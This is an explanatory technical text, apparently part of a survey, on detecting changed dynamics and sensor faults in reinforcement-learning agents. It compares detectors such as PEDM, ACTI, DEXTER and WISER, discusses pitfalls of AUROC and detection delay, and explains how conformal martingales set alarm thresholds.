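For a single sensor, the squared Mahalanobis distance is the square of the number of standard deviations between the reading and its average. For several sensors, it also accounts for how their readings normally vary together. Suppose a warehouse robot measures its speed and its motor current, which have a correlation of 0.9. If both are one standard deviation above average, the score is about 1. If the speed is one standard deviation above average and the current is one below, the score is 20, although neither reading is unusual by itself.

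A density detector estimates how common observations like x were in training, and its score is the negative logarithm of that density. It improves on the distance score when the data form clusters. If the robot is always either at the shelves or at the dock, the distance score is zero at its average position, even though the robot never goes there. However, density estimates become unreliable when there are many sensors.

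An autoencoder is a neural network that compresses an observation and then tries to reconstruct it. Its novelty score is the squared difference between the original and the reconstruction. This score should be small only for familiar observations, but a powerful network can also reconstruct unfamiliar ones well.

An agent can also train several networks on different samples of its experience and measure how much their predictions of the next state differ. As with MBCD's ensemble, the predictions tend to differ more where data are scarce. This score doesn't depend on what happens next, so the agent can calculate it before it acts.

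### Changed appearance and changed dynamics

| | Same dynamics | Changed dynamics |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar observations | An ordinary working day | Someone doubles the floor's friction |
| Unfamiliar observations | Someone repaints the room, or the robot enters an aisle it has never visited | Someone moves the robot to a gravel yard |

A perfect detector of unfamiliar observations would raise an alarm in the bottom row, and a perfect detector of changed dynamics in the right-hand column. After the repainting, every camera image is new, but "forward" still moves the robot one cell. When friction doubles, every image looks familiar, and the only evidence of the change is how far the robot travels after each command.

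Changed dynamics can also lead an agent into unfamiliar states. In one *OOD-RL-Bench* test, a simulated lunar lander's engines repeated an old command more and more often. The density detector separated these flights from normal ones better than the other seven detectors did, because the lander soon reached states that were rare in training.

The unvisited aisle is a harder case than the new paint, because the robot's predictions may fail there too. *Guaranteeing Out-Of-Distribution Detection in Deep RL via Transition Estimation* (Prashant, Easwaran and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes a poorly known state from a changed transition rule by comparing how improbable a transition was with how uncertain the agent was about its future reward. An improbable transition in a state where the agent was uncertain suggests that it hadn't learned enough about that state. If the agent was confident, either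 the rule has changed or the outcome is naturally very random.

Their own detector, COTD, raises the same alarm for unfamiliar states and changed rules. Five networks learn to reconstruct the next state, given the current one, and the alarm goes off if all five reconstruction errors exceed a threshold. The researchers measured its performance by AUROC, the probability that a detector scores a randomly chosen abnormal case higher than a randomly chosen normal one, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect separation. Across four simulated environments, COTD scored between 0.77 and 0.94 on unfamiliar states and between 0.73 and 0.81 on changed rules.

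The guarantee in the paper's title is weaker than it sounds. To detect 95% of abnormal transitions, the published COTD algorithm sets the threshold so low that about 95% of each network's ordinary errors also exceed it. Requiring all five networks to agree reduces false alarms but can also make COTD miss abnormal transitions. The guarantee also depends on changes making the errors larger, which they don't always do.

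### How well do detectors find changed dynamics?

Danesh and Fern built an early benchmark for this problem in *Out-of-Distribution Dynamics Detection*. They trained agents in seven simulated environments and introduced eight kinds of fault at random times. Four affected the sensors, for example by adding noise or fixing a reading at zero. The other four changed the dynamics through wind from the left, wind from the right, different gravity and altered body parts.

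They tested four detectors, all of which predicted future observations. Across environments, the detectors' average AUROC ranged from 0.92 to 0.96 for sensor faults and from 0.77 to 0.83 for changed dynamics. The changes in dynamics, which were harder to detect, also tended to reduce the agents' reward more.

None of those detectors used the agent's actions as an input. PEDM, the ensemble detector that Haider and colleagues introduced in 2023, does. Each of its networks draws samples of possible next states. In the version that *OOD-RL-Bench* uses, the score is

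min ‖s′ − ŝ‖²,

the squared distance between the actual next state s′ and the nearest sample ŝ.

Using only the nearest sample prevents many false alarms, but it can hide a change in how often an outcome occurs. Suppose the robot's model has learned that one move in 20 slips, and PEDM draws 100 samples. At least one sample will almost certainly be a slip, so a real slip gets a score near zero. If someone polishes the floor and half the moves slip, each slip still gets a score near zero.

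*Action-Conditioned Transition Irreversibility for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Reinforcement Learning* (Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew, November 2026) made a much broader comparison, testing 15 detectors in six environments with ten separately trained agents in each. The paper's own method, ACTI, performed best overall. It uses one network to estimate how likely the next state is given the current state and action, and another to estimate how likely the current state is given the next one. ACTI takes the difference between the two log-likelihoods, measures how far that difference is from its normal value at that step of the episode, and averages the result over the last 20 steps.

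Without the network that works backwards, AUROC was about the same and alarms came two steps sooner, so the researchers recommend the simpler version.

| Detector | Average over the four main faults | Altered motion, lunar lander | Altered motion, Acrobot | Delayed observations, lunar lander |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance | 0.83 | 0.55 | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| Density | 0.72 | 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.51 |
| Autoencoder | 0.86 | 0.59 | 0.54 | 0.51 |
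| Ensemble disagreement | 0.86 | 0.54 | 0.59 | 0.52 |
| PEDM | 0.92 | 0.79 | 0.95 | 0.73 |
| ACTI | 0.96 | 0.81 | 0.96 | 0.68 |

All the numbers are AUROC. The first column provides little evidence about changed dynamics, because three of its four faults altered only the recorded observations. "Altered motion" did change the dynamics, multiplying every change of state by up to 2.5. On this fault, the measures of unfamiliarity did only slightly better than guessing on the lander and on Acrobot, a swinging two-link arm. They did much better on the same kind of fault in the video game Breakout, where the distance detector scored 0.84 and PEDM 0.73, probably because the researchers applied the fault there to the observations, not to the game itself.

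Dynamics that change for only one action are harder still. On Acrobot, no detector scored above 0.65 on this kind of fault.

Knowing the agent's actions helps detect delayed observations. An observation from a few steps ago looks normal, and so does the transition to the next delayed observation, but these transitions no longer match the agent's actions. On the lander, ACTI scored about 0.68 with actions and 0.52 without them. But across the four main faults, including actions raised AUROC by only 0.01, probably because these agents nearly always chose the same action in a given state, so the action could already be predicted from the state.

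### When only the time structure changes

*Rethinking Out-of-Distribution Detection for Reinforcement Learning* points out that most benchmarks add fresh random noise at every step, whereas a smudge on a camera lens causes similar errors in one image after another. The paper therefore introduces tests in which the sensors are noisy from the start. When the change occurs, the amount of noise stays the same, but each error begins to resemble earlier ones.

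In the simplest test, the observations are pure noise. Before the change, the best prediction is always the average, regardless of earlier observations. Suppose four errors before the change are 0.8, −1.1, 0.4 and −0.6, and four after it are 0.8, 1.1, 0.6 and 0.4. Their sizes are the same, so a detector that uses only size gives the same four scores in a different order. PEDM had an AUROC of about 0.5 in this test. Adding up its scores with CUSUM didn't help, because the evidence was in the signs and order of the errors, which the scores didn't preserve.

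PEDM did little better when the researchers added correlated noise to simulated control tasks, averaging 0.59 with noise in the observations and 0.57 with noise in the states. The one clear exception was a robot arm called Reacher, where PEDM scored between 0.81 and 0.87 when each observation error resembled the one before it.

The researchers' own detector, DEXTER, calculates hundreds of statistics from the last ten readings of each sensor, including how strongly successive readings correlate. It then measures how easily random splits of the data separate these statistics from those seen in training. DEXTER scored 0.89 and 0.83 on the two versions of the pure-noise test and beat PEDM in nearly all the other tests. But it also did poorly when the noise affected Reacher's states, scoring between 0.51 and 0.70.

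On ordinary changes, such as extra force or a heavier body, the better detector depended on the size of the change. DEXTER did better in nine of ten tests with minor changes, and PEDM did better in nine of ten with severe ones. In the pole-balancing versions of the severe tests, PEDM with CUSUM needed only one to three steps to detect the change. The researchers suggest that a robot could run both detectors.

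DEXTER's hundreds of statistics may be more than it needs. Aljaafari, Torr and colleagues (2025), in *DEEDEE*, replaced them with two, the average of the recent readings and a measure of how similar the latest reading is to the others. They report about 600 times less computation and an average gain of about five percentage points in accuracy. The similarity measure is

s × exp(−d/σ²),

where d is the sum of squared differences between the latest reading and each earlier one in the window, and s and σ are settings. With ten readings of independent noise of variance 1, d averages 18. If successive readings have a correlation of 0.95 and the variance stays at 1, it averages about 4. The similarity therefore rises even though no single reading is unusual.

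### Why a high AUROC can hide a poor alarm

AUROC compares the scores of individual steps, but an agent needs one alarm soon after a change and few before it. Suppose an episode continues for 334 steps after a change. For the first 100, a detector's scores are no better than random guesses, and for the rest they are higher than any normal score. Its AUROC is 0.85, even though it gives the agent no useful warning for the first 100 steps.

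AUROC also doesn't depend on the alarm threshold. In *OOD-RL-Bench*, PEDM had the highest average AUROC, 0.87, and the longest average delay, 272 steps out of a possible 334. The benchmark set PEDM's threshold at the highest score from a set of normal transitions, so even clearly raised scores often didn't trigger an alarm. For altered motion, PEDM had an AUROC of 0.93 and a delay of 297 steps. A detector that used simple statistics of recent observations had an AUROC of 0.90 and a delay of 27 steps, but its threshold was less strict.

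Mittag and colleagues later set nearly all their thresholds at the level that 5% of normal scores exceed, so an agent gets a false alarm on about one normal step in 20. PEDM's average delay was then 12.5 steps and ACTI's was 11.1, although the mix of faults and environments was also different. A detector that raised alarms at random on 5% of steps would have an average delay of about 20 steps. The distance detector averaged 53 steps and DEXTER averaged 46. They could be slower than random alarms because false alarms tend to come in clusters with long gaps between them, and because some weak faults may go undetected for most of an episode.

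The short delays in Danesh and Fern's benchmark have the same problem. In its pole-balancing task, the detectors raised alarms on 18% of normal steps and took 6.8 steps on average to detect changed dynamics. Raising alarms at random at that rate would take about 5.6 steps on average. Danesh and Fern acknowledge that the false-alarm rate would need to fall by orders of magnitude for practical use.

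A detector can also get a high AUROC for reasons unrelated to any fault, because many benchmarks compare scores from before and after a change in the same episode, and later steps are often harder to predict even in a normal episode. Under this method, a score that only counted time steps would get a perfect AUROC, because every step after the change comes later than every step before it. One *OOD-RL-Bench* detector, which measures how quickly similar trajectories diverge, had an AUROC of 0.90 under this method. When the researchers instead compared each step with the same step of a fault-free run, its AUROC fell to 0.54. In the later study, Mittag and colleagues labelled the last two-thirds of normal episodes as faulty, and eight of the 15 detectors appeared to detect the nonexistent fault.

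Comparing matching steps of runs with and without a fault makes a benchmark fairer, but a deployed robot has no fault-free version of its current run to compare with. ACTI partly compensates by using a separate normal range for each step of an episode. This works if similar things happen at the same step in each episode, which may not be true for a warehouse robot that takes orders as they arrive.

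It is more informative to limit how many normal episodes contain any false alarm, then measure the detection delay. A CUSUM version of DEXTER, designed to raise false alarms in 1% of normal episodes, detected correlated observation noise after 8 to 43 steps on average in pole balancing and Acrobot. However, the published algorithm sets the alarm threshold using a running total that can fall below zero, while the detector keeps its total at zero or above. The detector's total is therefore never lower and often higher, so the true false-alarm rate may be above 1%.

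## Which prediction errors matter for the task, and which are noise?

Even a reliable alarm shows only that an agent's predictions have failed. Depending on the cause, the agent should ignore the observation, explore further or discard a rule it has relied on.

### Randomness, ignorance and change

Suppose the warehouse robot chooses "forward" but stays where it is. Its wheels may have slipped, as they do on 5% of moves. It may be in an aisle it has hardly visited, where it doesn't yet know how often its wheels slip. Or someone may have polished the floor, so that its wheels now slip more often. Payzan-LeNestour and Bossaerts (2011), in *Risk, Unexpected Uncertainty, and Estimation Uncertainty*, call these possibilities risk, estimation uncertainty and unexpected uncertainty, respectively. Machine learning researchers usually call the first two aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty.

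Practice reduces the prediction error that comes from not knowing a lever's payout rate, but not the error that comes from random payouts. For a new lever with a uniform prior, the agent's expected squared error is 0.25, and a third of that comes from not knowing the rate. After 18 successes in 20 pulls, the expected error is 0.118, and only 4% of it comes from not knowing the rate. After 218 pulls with 29 failures, the expected error is still 0.118, but that share is less than 0.5%. If the lever then breaks and stops paying out, the squared error jumps to 0.75 on every pull, at a time when the agent is very confident in its estimate of the rate.

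Some prediction errors persist however much data an agent collects. *Exploration by Random Network Distillation* (2018) lists causes of error besides randomness and scarce data, including missing information and a model too simple for the task. For example, if a robot can't sense the weight of its load, its stopping distance will seem random however long it practises.

### The noisy television

Lasting prediction errors are a problem for curious agents, which explore by giving themselves a bonus for things they can't predict. Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed such a bonus in 1991. It works well until the agent finds a television showing white noise. The agent can then collect the bonus forever by watching, because no model can predict the next image. *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* (2018) tested this by putting a television in a virtual maze and giving the agent an action that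 changed the channel. It found that randomness can be a problem for such agents.

A change detector that uses raw error has a similar problem. If its threshold is low, it raises an alarm whenever the robot faces the screen. If the threshold is high enough to prevent this, the detector may miss real changes elsewhere.

One solution is to reward ensemble disagreement instead of error. Pathak, Gandhi and Gupta (2019), in *Self-Supervised Exploration via Disagreement*, trained five networks to predict the next state and used the bonus

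average over networks of ‖fᵢ(s, a) − f̄(s, a)‖²,

where fᵢ is one network's prediction and f̄ is the average prediction. With enough white noise to learn from, all five networks predict the same average picture. Their errors stay large, but their disagreement disappears. In an unexplored aisle they still disagree.

Disagreement among the networks separates randomness from ignorance, but it doesn't detect change, because it doesn't depend on what happens next. If someone polishes a familiar floor, all five networks will keep making the same prediction, which is now wrong, and their disagreement will stay low until they train on new data.

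Another solution is to reward learning progress, the fall in error as the model trains. In *Beyond Noisy-TVs*, Hou, An and Du (2025) use a second network to estimate the expected error of the model's previous version, then compare the model's current error with that estimate. They tested this in a virtual maze with 2,176 places, where choosing to stand still replaced the agent's view with a random photograph. Their agent visited 1,340 places on average, more than any rival.

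In a simpler task, adding a similar distraction reduced their agent's coverage from 77% to 67%, and that of an agent using disagreement from 91% to 61%. Disagreement worked better without noise. Their agent's lead with noise is weak evidence, because each agent was run only five times and their agent's results varied by about 15 points.

Learning progress can't reliably separate ignorance from change either. When Hou and colleagues' agent reached a new region of the video game Montezuma's Revenge, its bonus rose sharply. The bonus could also rise sharply when an agent relearns a familiar floor that someone has polished. The order in which the bonus falls and rises might distinguish the two cases. In a familiar place, the second network predicts a small error, so the bonus should turn negative just after a change, then positive as the model relearns. Hou and colleagues didn't test this.

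An agent can also estimate how much error will remain after training and subtract it from the current error. *Escaping Stochastic Traps with Aleatoric Mapping Agents* (Mavor-Parker, Young and colleagues, 2021) does this with a network that predicts both the next state and the variance of the noise. *Curiosity-Critic* (Bhaskara and Wang, 2026) trains a separate critic network to predict the remaining error in each situation.

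On the old floor, the robot's best prediction for "forward" is 0.95 cells, with an average squared error of about 0.05. On the polished floor, where half the moves fail, the same prediction has an average squared error of 0.45, which is 0.40 more than expected. Relearning can remove only half of this excess, because the polished floor is also noisier, and even the best prediction there, 0.5 cells, has an average squared error of 0.25.

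The critic also keeps learning, so it will gradually learn to predict the larger error. Bhaskara and Wang report that their critic settles well before the world model does, which helps exploration. After a change, however, a fast critic might treat the new errors as unavoidable before the world model has learned the new rule.

### Is the world noisier, or has it changed?

Noise and change both make outcomes harder to predict. An agent should learn more slowly when observations are noisier, because each one is less informative, but faster when the environment is changing, because old observations go out of date.

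Piray and Daw (2021), in *A model for learning based on the joint estimation of stochasticity*, call these two properties stochasticity and volatility. They start from the Kalman filter, a standard method for tracking a quantity that drifts. Stochasticity, s, is the variance of the noise in each observation. Volatility, v, is the variance of the true value's movement from one step to the next. The agent moves its estimate by a fraction α of each prediction error, where

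α = (w + v) / (w + v + s)

and w is the agent's remaining uncertainty about the true value. After each observation, w becomes (1 − α)(w + v). The learning rate α therefore rises with volatility and falls with stochasticity.

The table shows what happens once the learning rate has settled, for the values of v and s from Piray and Daw's simulations.

| Volatility | Stochasticity | Average squared prediction error | Learning rate | Correlation between successive changes in the observations |
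|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 2.0 | 50% | −0.40 |
| 1.5 | 1 | 3.2 | 69% | −0.29 |
| 0.5 | 3 | 4.5 | 33% | −0.46 |
| 1.5 | 3 | 6.0 | 50% | −0.40 |

The first and last rows have the same learning rate, although the errors in the last row are three times as large. The agent therefore can't set its learning rate from the size of the errors alone.

The order of the observations can help distinguish noise from a change in the true value. If noise makes one observation too high, the next will usually be lower. If the true value has risen, later observations tend to stay high. Successive changes in the observations have a correlation of −0.5 with noise alone and zero with volatility (change in the true value) alone. Piray and Daw express the same principle differently, noting that volatility makes successive observations more alike and stochasticity (noise) makes them less alike.

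An agent that ignores either volatility or stochasticity will misinterpret the other. *A simple model for learning in volatile environments* (Piray and Daw, 2020) introduces a model that learns volatility but treats stochasticity as known. Piray and Daw's 2021 paper shows that a model of this kind mistakes extra noise for change and speeds up its learning when it should slow down. A model that can't learn volatility makes the opposite mistake, treating change as noise.

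Piray and Daw use this to explain a puzzle about animal learning. Animals that have always received a reward after a signal stop responding soon after the rewards end, but animals that received it only half the time keep responding for longer. This is reasonable for the same reason as in the lever example. Four failures in a row were strong evidence that a lever that used to give a reward 90% of the time had stopped working. If it used to give a reward half the time, each failure only doubles the odds that it has stopped working, so the same level of evidence takes 14 failures.

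People usually adjust how fast they learn in the right direction, but not always. In *Dissociating volatility and stochasticity reveals transdiagnostic computational signatures of psychopathology* (Fang and Piray, 2026), 2,532 people tried to catch bags of coins dropped by a hidden bird. The bird's movements created volatility, and the wind created stochasticity. On average, participants learned faster when the bird moved more and slower when the wind was stronger. But 349 responded to strong wind by learning faster, as if the bird had moved, and 315 responded to a more mobile bird by learning more slowly. Another 526 clearly made both adjustments correctly, and the rest fitted none of these groups.

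Knowing that change is possible also helps. Payzan-LeNestour and Bossaerts had people choose among six options whose payout probabilities sometimes jumped. Participants who weren't told about the jumps remained unaware of them, according to questionnaires at the end. They may have attributed the unexpected results to ordinary bad luck.

### Errors that matter for the task

An agent may predict most of what it observes correctly and still miss the one detail it needs. Suppose the robot's camera produces greyscale images of 64 by 64 pixels, with brightness from 0 to 1, and flickering lights cause a typical error of 0.1 in each pixel. The squared errors add up to about 41 per image, and this total typically varies by 0.9 between images. If a key one pixel wide disappears, the total rises by at most about 1, so it will look almost normal even though the robot may be unable to open the loading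 dock.

Training has the same problem. A model that learns by reconstructing images can reduce its error more by learning the pattern of the lights than by learning where the key is.

A world model such as DreamerV3 makes several kinds of prediction, and an agent can monitor the error in each:

| Error | What the agent compares | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Pixel | Predicted and actual images | Small but important objects |
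| Latent | The state it predicted and the state it infers from the new image | Details the model has learned to leave out |
| Reward | Predicted and actual rewards | Changes that haven't affected a reward yet |
| Value | Expected future reward before and after a step | Changes that matter only for another goal |

The value V(s) of a state is the total reward the agent expects from then on, with later rewards counting for less. The value prediction error after one step is

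r + γV(s′) − V(s),

where r is the reward, s′ is the next state and γ is the discount, the factor by which a reward loses value for each step of delay.

Suppose a delivery is worth 1, γ is 0.99, and the robot is ten cells from the dock. The value of its state is about 0.90. A slip has a latent surprise of 3 nats but a value error of only −0.009, because it delays the robot by just one move. If the robot sees that the key is gone and knows that it can't deliver without the key, the value error is about −0.90.

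Value equivalence applies this idea to the whole model. A model is value-equivalent to the environment if both give the same average of r + γV(s′) from every state, for every policy and value function in a chosen set. Such a model doesn't need to predict the lights. An agent could look for changes in this average and ignore changes in the picture that don't affect it.

Task-informed abstractions use rewards to divide up the image. In one design, two models learn at the same time and reconstruct each image jointly. The first must also predict rewards, while training discourages the second from carrying information about them. The second model can then represent the flickering lights, leaving the first to represent the key.

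Both approaches depend on the task the agent had during training. Suppose the robot delivers only to the south dock and someone locks the north dock. The value of every state stays the same, so a detector based on value doesn't detect the change. If deliveries switch to the north dock a week later, the robot will plan a route through a locked door. Suk and Kpotufe's bandit algorithm has a similar limitation because it is designed to ignore changes that don't affect its current reward much.

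The designer can reduce this problem by including value functions for goals the agent may have later, but only if they can list those goals. Otherwise, the agent can use value errors to decide what needs attention now and record other errors in its dynamics model for later.

As Mavor-Parker and colleagues explain, inverse dynamics features (IDF) are a different filter, designed to keep only what the agent can influence. They help the agent ignore a television it can't control, but not one it can control with a remote. In Hou and colleagues' simpler task, where one of the agent's own actions produced noise, the coverage of an agent using IDF fell from 91% to 13%.

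### Using surprise to reject observations

*World Model Robustness via Surprise Recognition* (Zollicoffer, Chopra and colleagues, CVPR Findings 2026) presents WISER, a method for agents whose observations are corrupted by glare, noise or faulty equipment. WISER treats surprise as a sign that the sensors may be unreliable, whereas most methods in earlier sections treat it as a sign that the environment may have changed.

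For an agent with several sensors, WISER uses DreamerV3's latent surprise. It works as follows:

1. It calculates the surprise from each sensor alone.
2. It ranks the sensors from most to least surprising.
3. It removes them one at a time in that order and recalculates the surprise.
4. It uses the combination with the lowest surprise to choose the next action.

With seven sensors, this takes about 14 calculations, while trying every combination would take more than 100. Missing sensors could themselves cause surprise, so the researchers randomly hide some during training.

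For an agent with one camera, the main version of WISER uses reconstruction error instead. It rejects an image if the error is more than five standard deviations from its normal average and cleaning up the image doesn't help. The agent then acts on its world model's prediction. This prediction can drift from reality, so the agent corrects its estimate when it next accepts an image.

Tests of WISER used CARLA, a driving simulator, and Safety Gymnasium, where simulated robots must reach goals or press buttons while avoiding hazards. In CARLA, up to five sensors failed during right turns, stops at signs and four-lane driving. WISER generally scored higher than agents without sensor selection, including one trained on noisy images. However, at least one sensor always worked in these tests.

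The 2025 preprint of *World Model Robustness via Surprise Recognition* also compares two ways to reject images from a single camera in the four-lane task. One uses latent surprise, and the other uses a classifier trained on 200,000 images with and without Gaussian noise. These are the average driving scores with 75% of images corrupted:

| Corruption | Latent surprise | Trained classifier |
|---|---|---|
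| Gaussian noise | 242 | 572 |
| Blocked areas | 276 | 484 |
| Colour fringes | 106 | −188 |
| Glare | 100 | −578 |
| Unstable brightness | 72 | −466 |

The classifier did better than surprise on the noise it had trained on and on blocked areas, but far worse on the other three faults. Surprise was more reliable across unfamiliar faults, although the scores varied widely between runs.

The researchers also applied the rejection method to Cosmos, a model that predicts video. They corrupted 75% of a video of a robot pouring liquid and scored the quality of the continuation. Rejection raised the average score from 0.755 to 0.810, about 7%. The gain was largest for unstable brightness, from 0.719 to 0.812, and smallest for blocked areas, from 0.787 to 0.810. These scores measure how good and consistent the video looks, so they don't show whether a robot would act better.

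### Ignore it or learn from it?

Rejecting surprising observations can hide a real change. Suppose a robot's wheel sensors count turns and its camera shows its position. On a polished floor, the wheels turn normally but the robot often stays in place. The wheel readings still match the old model's predictions, but the camera readings don't. A method that chooses the least surprising sensors might reject the camera, the only sensor that shows the change.

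In one of the preprint's experiments, the researchers reprogrammed some cows in Crafter, a survival game, to attack like zombies. They classed this as "semantic noise", along with a change in the colour of the grass. Relying on the least surprising view of the game seemed to make the agent more stable. But the attacks were a real change in the rules, and an agent that only filters its observations never learns to avoid those cows. The researchers describe this experiment as outside their main scope.

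The strength of a surprise doesn't determine how an agent should respond to it. In *Statistical context dictates the relationship between feedback-related EEG signals and learning*, Nassar, Bruckner and Frank (2019) asked people to predict where a hidden cannon would fire. In some blocks, a surprising shot meant that the cannon's aim had changed. In others, it was a stray shot that didn't help predict the next one. Both kinds of surprise increased the same brain signal, the P300. A larger signal predicted more learning when the aim could change and less when stray shots were likely.

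In *Fluctuations in arousal reflect latent state transitions that facilitate behavioural optimization*, Li, Marble and colleagues (2026) found the same pattern for pupil size in a task with colours. They had told participants which kind of surprise to expect, which an agent without such instructions has to work out for itself.

One way to tell whether an error matters is to check whether it persists, as in Bayesian change detection with outliers. After a one-off event such as a stray shot, the old predictions work again, but after a change-point they keep failing. An agent should measure persistence over relevant occasions as well as time steps. If it meets a cow only once in 100 steps, attacks by cows will look like isolated accidents unless it compares each encounter with its other encounters with cows.

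An agent can't always identify the cause of prediction errors from their persistence, because a permanently broken camera also produces persistent errors. If the camera shows only white noise, more training won't improve the agent's predictions, and this lack of progress can help rule out a change in the environment's rules. But the agent can learn to predict the images from an upside-down camera, so progress doesn't prove that the rules have changed. The agent needs another sensor or a test movement to find out whether its actions still have their old effects.

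The agent doesn't have to decide immediately whether a prediction error matters or is noise. It can leave a suspicious observation out of its next decision but store it for later. If the stored observations follow a consistent pattern, it can train a new model on them. Until then, it keeps acting on the old rules, so waiting is safer when the surprise is a brief burst of glare than when it is a cow that attacks.

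## How can an alarm threshold be set when the errors follow no known distribution?

The earlier threshold of 3.72 standard deviations gives one false alarm in 10,000 steps only if the robot's errors follow a bell curve. The errors of a neural world model are usually skewed, with many small values and a few very large ones. If they follow an exponential distribution, the same threshold gives a false alarm about once in 112 steps. The errors are also correlated over time. For example, a robot that makes a large error on a bumpy stretch of floor will probably make another at the next step. The errors also depend on the robot's behaviour, so a threshold that suits slow driving may be too low for fast driving.

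With a false-alarm rate of only 0.1% per step, an agent gets about 10 false alarms in 10,000 steps, which is just over eight minutes at 20 steps a second. The real rate can be much higher than the intended one. In *The Premise Is the Problem*, Han, Li and colleagues (2026) monitored programs that forecast electricity use, traffic and weather. They used a textbook cutoff that only 0.1% of normal errors should exceed. On the original data, with no faults added, the median false-alarm rate was 34%.

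### Thresholds from recorded errors

The simplest method is to record errors under normal conditions and take the threshold from them. Suppose the threshold is the largest of the robot's n recorded errors. If the next normal error is equally likely to take any place in the ranking, its chance of exceeding the threshold is 1/(n + 1), whatever distribution the errors follow. A false alarm rate of 0.1% per step therefore requires at least 999 recorded errors.

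This works only if the errors are exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of them is equally probable. Independent errors from one fixed distribution are exchangeable.

The same ranking gives each new error a conformal p-value:

p = (number of larger errors + u × number of equal errors) / n.

Here n is the number of errors so far, including the new one, which counts as equal to itself, and u is a random number between 0 and 1. A small p-value means an unusually large error. Vovk, Petej and colleagues (2021) explain in *Retrain or not retrain* that the p-values of exchangeable errors are independent and spread evenly between 0 and 1. The agent can therefore test for change without knowing how its errors are distributed.

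An agent could raise an alarm whenever the p-value is at most α. Nguyen and Wang (2026), in *Statistical process control via p-values*, prove that the average wait for a false alarm is at least 1/α if each p-value is valid given everything that came before. If each is valid only on its own, the average wait is still at least (1 + 1/α)/2, however strongly the p-values are correlated. With α at 0.001, correlation can therefore cut the average wait from 1,000 steps to about 500, but no further. Like the Shewhart chart, this rule is slow to detect small changes.

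### Betting on large errors

A conformal test martingale accumulates the evidence as the capital of an imaginary gambler, who starts with 1 and bets at every step that the p-value, p, will be small. One simple bet multiplies the capital by 1.5 − p. If the p-values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, this multiplier averages exactly 1, so the gambler can't expect to make a profit.

Suppose the robot has already recorded 99 errors, and someone polishes the floor after step 3 of this made-up run. To keep the calculation simple, u is always 0.5.

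| Step | Larger errors so far | p-value | Multiplier | Capital |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 0.405 | 1.095 | 1.10 |
| 2 | 70 | 0.698 | 0.802 | 0.88 |
| 3 | 20 | 0.201 | 1.299 | 1.14 |
| 4 | 3 | 0.034 | 1.466 | 1.67 |
| 5 | 0 | 0.005 | 1.495 | 2.50 |
| 6 | 5 | 0.052 | 1.448 | 3.62 |
| 7 | 1 | 0.014 | 1.486 | 5.38 |
| 8 | 2 | 0.023 | 1.477 | 7.94 |

If the errors stay this large, the capital passes 100 at step 15, the twelfth step on the polished floor.

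An alarm set at 100 has at most a 1% chance of ever going off falsely, however long the robot runs. Suppose each gambler stops on reaching 100. Because the game is fair, their average capital can't exceed 1. If more than 1% of them reached 100, their capital alone would push the average above 1. More generally, the chance of ever reaching c is at most 1/c, a result called Ville's inequality.

This gambler would miss a fault that makes errors smaller. Vovk and colleagues therefore use the Simple Jumper, which starts by betting a third of the capital on small p-values and a third on large ones, and holds back the rest. At each step it moves a little capital among the three. In the example, it would need about three more steps to reach 100.

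A gambler who always bets on small p-values loses about 4% of the capital per step when nothing changes, and after a long quiet period must win back these losses before an alarm is possible. A running total without CUSUM's reset at zero has the same problem. Vovk and colleagues solve it with versions of CUSUM and Shiryaev-Roberts that measure growth from later starting points. These versions guarantee a minimum average time to a false alarm, which is weaker than a limit on the chance of ever having one.

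One test of the method used programs that predict the quality of wine, with the data switching from white wines to red. With a neural network and a threshold of 100, the median detection delay was 55 wines when the score kept the sign of the error and 88 when it used only the size. For another type of predictor, the delays were 156 and 720 wines. The direction of an error is therefore useful evidence here too.

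### Allowing for harmless changes

Suppose the robot starts taking a short cut through a bumpy aisle. Its errors grow, and an ordinary conformal martingale may raise an alarm, although the aisle is no bumpier than before. *WATCH* (Prinster, Han and colleagues, 2025) addresses this by weighting the recorded errors. If the robot now visits bumpy places five times as often, errors recorded there count five times as much. The alarm should then go off only if the new errors are larger than the weighted records would predict, or if the robot has too few records of bumpy places to estimate the weights well.

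Their main test used a model that made predictions from a survey of medical spending. When they changed only the mix of people, in a way that did no harm to the predictions, the ordinary martingale raised unnecessary alarms and the weighted one did not. They also changed the relationship that the model had learned, and measured the average delay over 200 runs:

| Data | Weighted martingale | Ordinary martingale | Earlier method that tracks how often predictions miss |
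|---|---|---|---|
| Medical spending | 115.8 | 114.8 | 536.6 |
| Bicycle rentals | 190.0 | 192.4 | 602.5 |
| Superconductors | 173.2 | 169.7 | 802.9 |

All three methods had at most a 1% chance of ever raising a false alarm. The weights helped avoid unnecessary alarms but made almost no difference to detection speed. The lead over the earlier method also depended on the type of guarantee. When the requirement was instead an average of 20,000 observations before a false alarm, the delays for bicycle rentals were nearly equal, at 155.6 and 154.3.

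Prinster and colleagues later found that their original theorem was wrong and added the condition that each new observation may depend on which values came before, but not on their order. Randomly ordered survey records meet this condition, but a moving robot's positions don't, because each position depends on the previous one.

### False alarms when nothing has changed

An agent's errors can fail to be exchangeable even in a fixed environment. Suppose the robot spends 10% of its time in the bumpy aisle and makes the largest 10% of its errors there. Over a long period its p-values are spread evenly, but every visit to the aisle produces a run of values below 0.1. Each of these values multiplies the gambler's capital by about 1.45, so a visit of 13 steps multiplies it by more than 100 and could cause a false alarm, even if the robot has visited the aisle hundreds of times.

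Han and colleagues measured how much correlation between scores can increase false alarms. Their forecasters predict the next 96 values at every step, so two successive scores share 95 of their 96 outcomes. In a simulation with no change, they ran a conformal martingale 60 times for 20,000 steps, with a threshold that should cause false alarms in at most about three runs. False alarms occurred in two or three runs when each score used fresh random noise, but in 58 or 59 when the scores overlapped, although each individual score had the same distribution in both cases. The 16-step predictions that Domberg and Schildbach used on their robots overlap in a similar way.

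Learning can also break exchangeability. In another of Han and colleagues' simulations, the alarm went off in all 60 runs when the forecaster was still learning how noisy its data were, but in only one to three runs when the noise estimate was fixed. Lengthening the warm-up from 500 to 2,000 steps also prevented these alarms, but an agent can't detect a change during the warm-up.

*CaDrift* (2026) found that several popular generators of artificial changing data produce independent samples, while real data sets showed correlation over time. A detector that rarely raises false alarms on this artificial data may therefore raise many on a robot.

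### Guarantees without exchangeability

Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo (2022), in *E-detectors*, replace exchangeability with an assumption that the designer can choose. An e-detector is a running score M, never negative, that satisfies

average of M at the stopping time ≤ average stopping time

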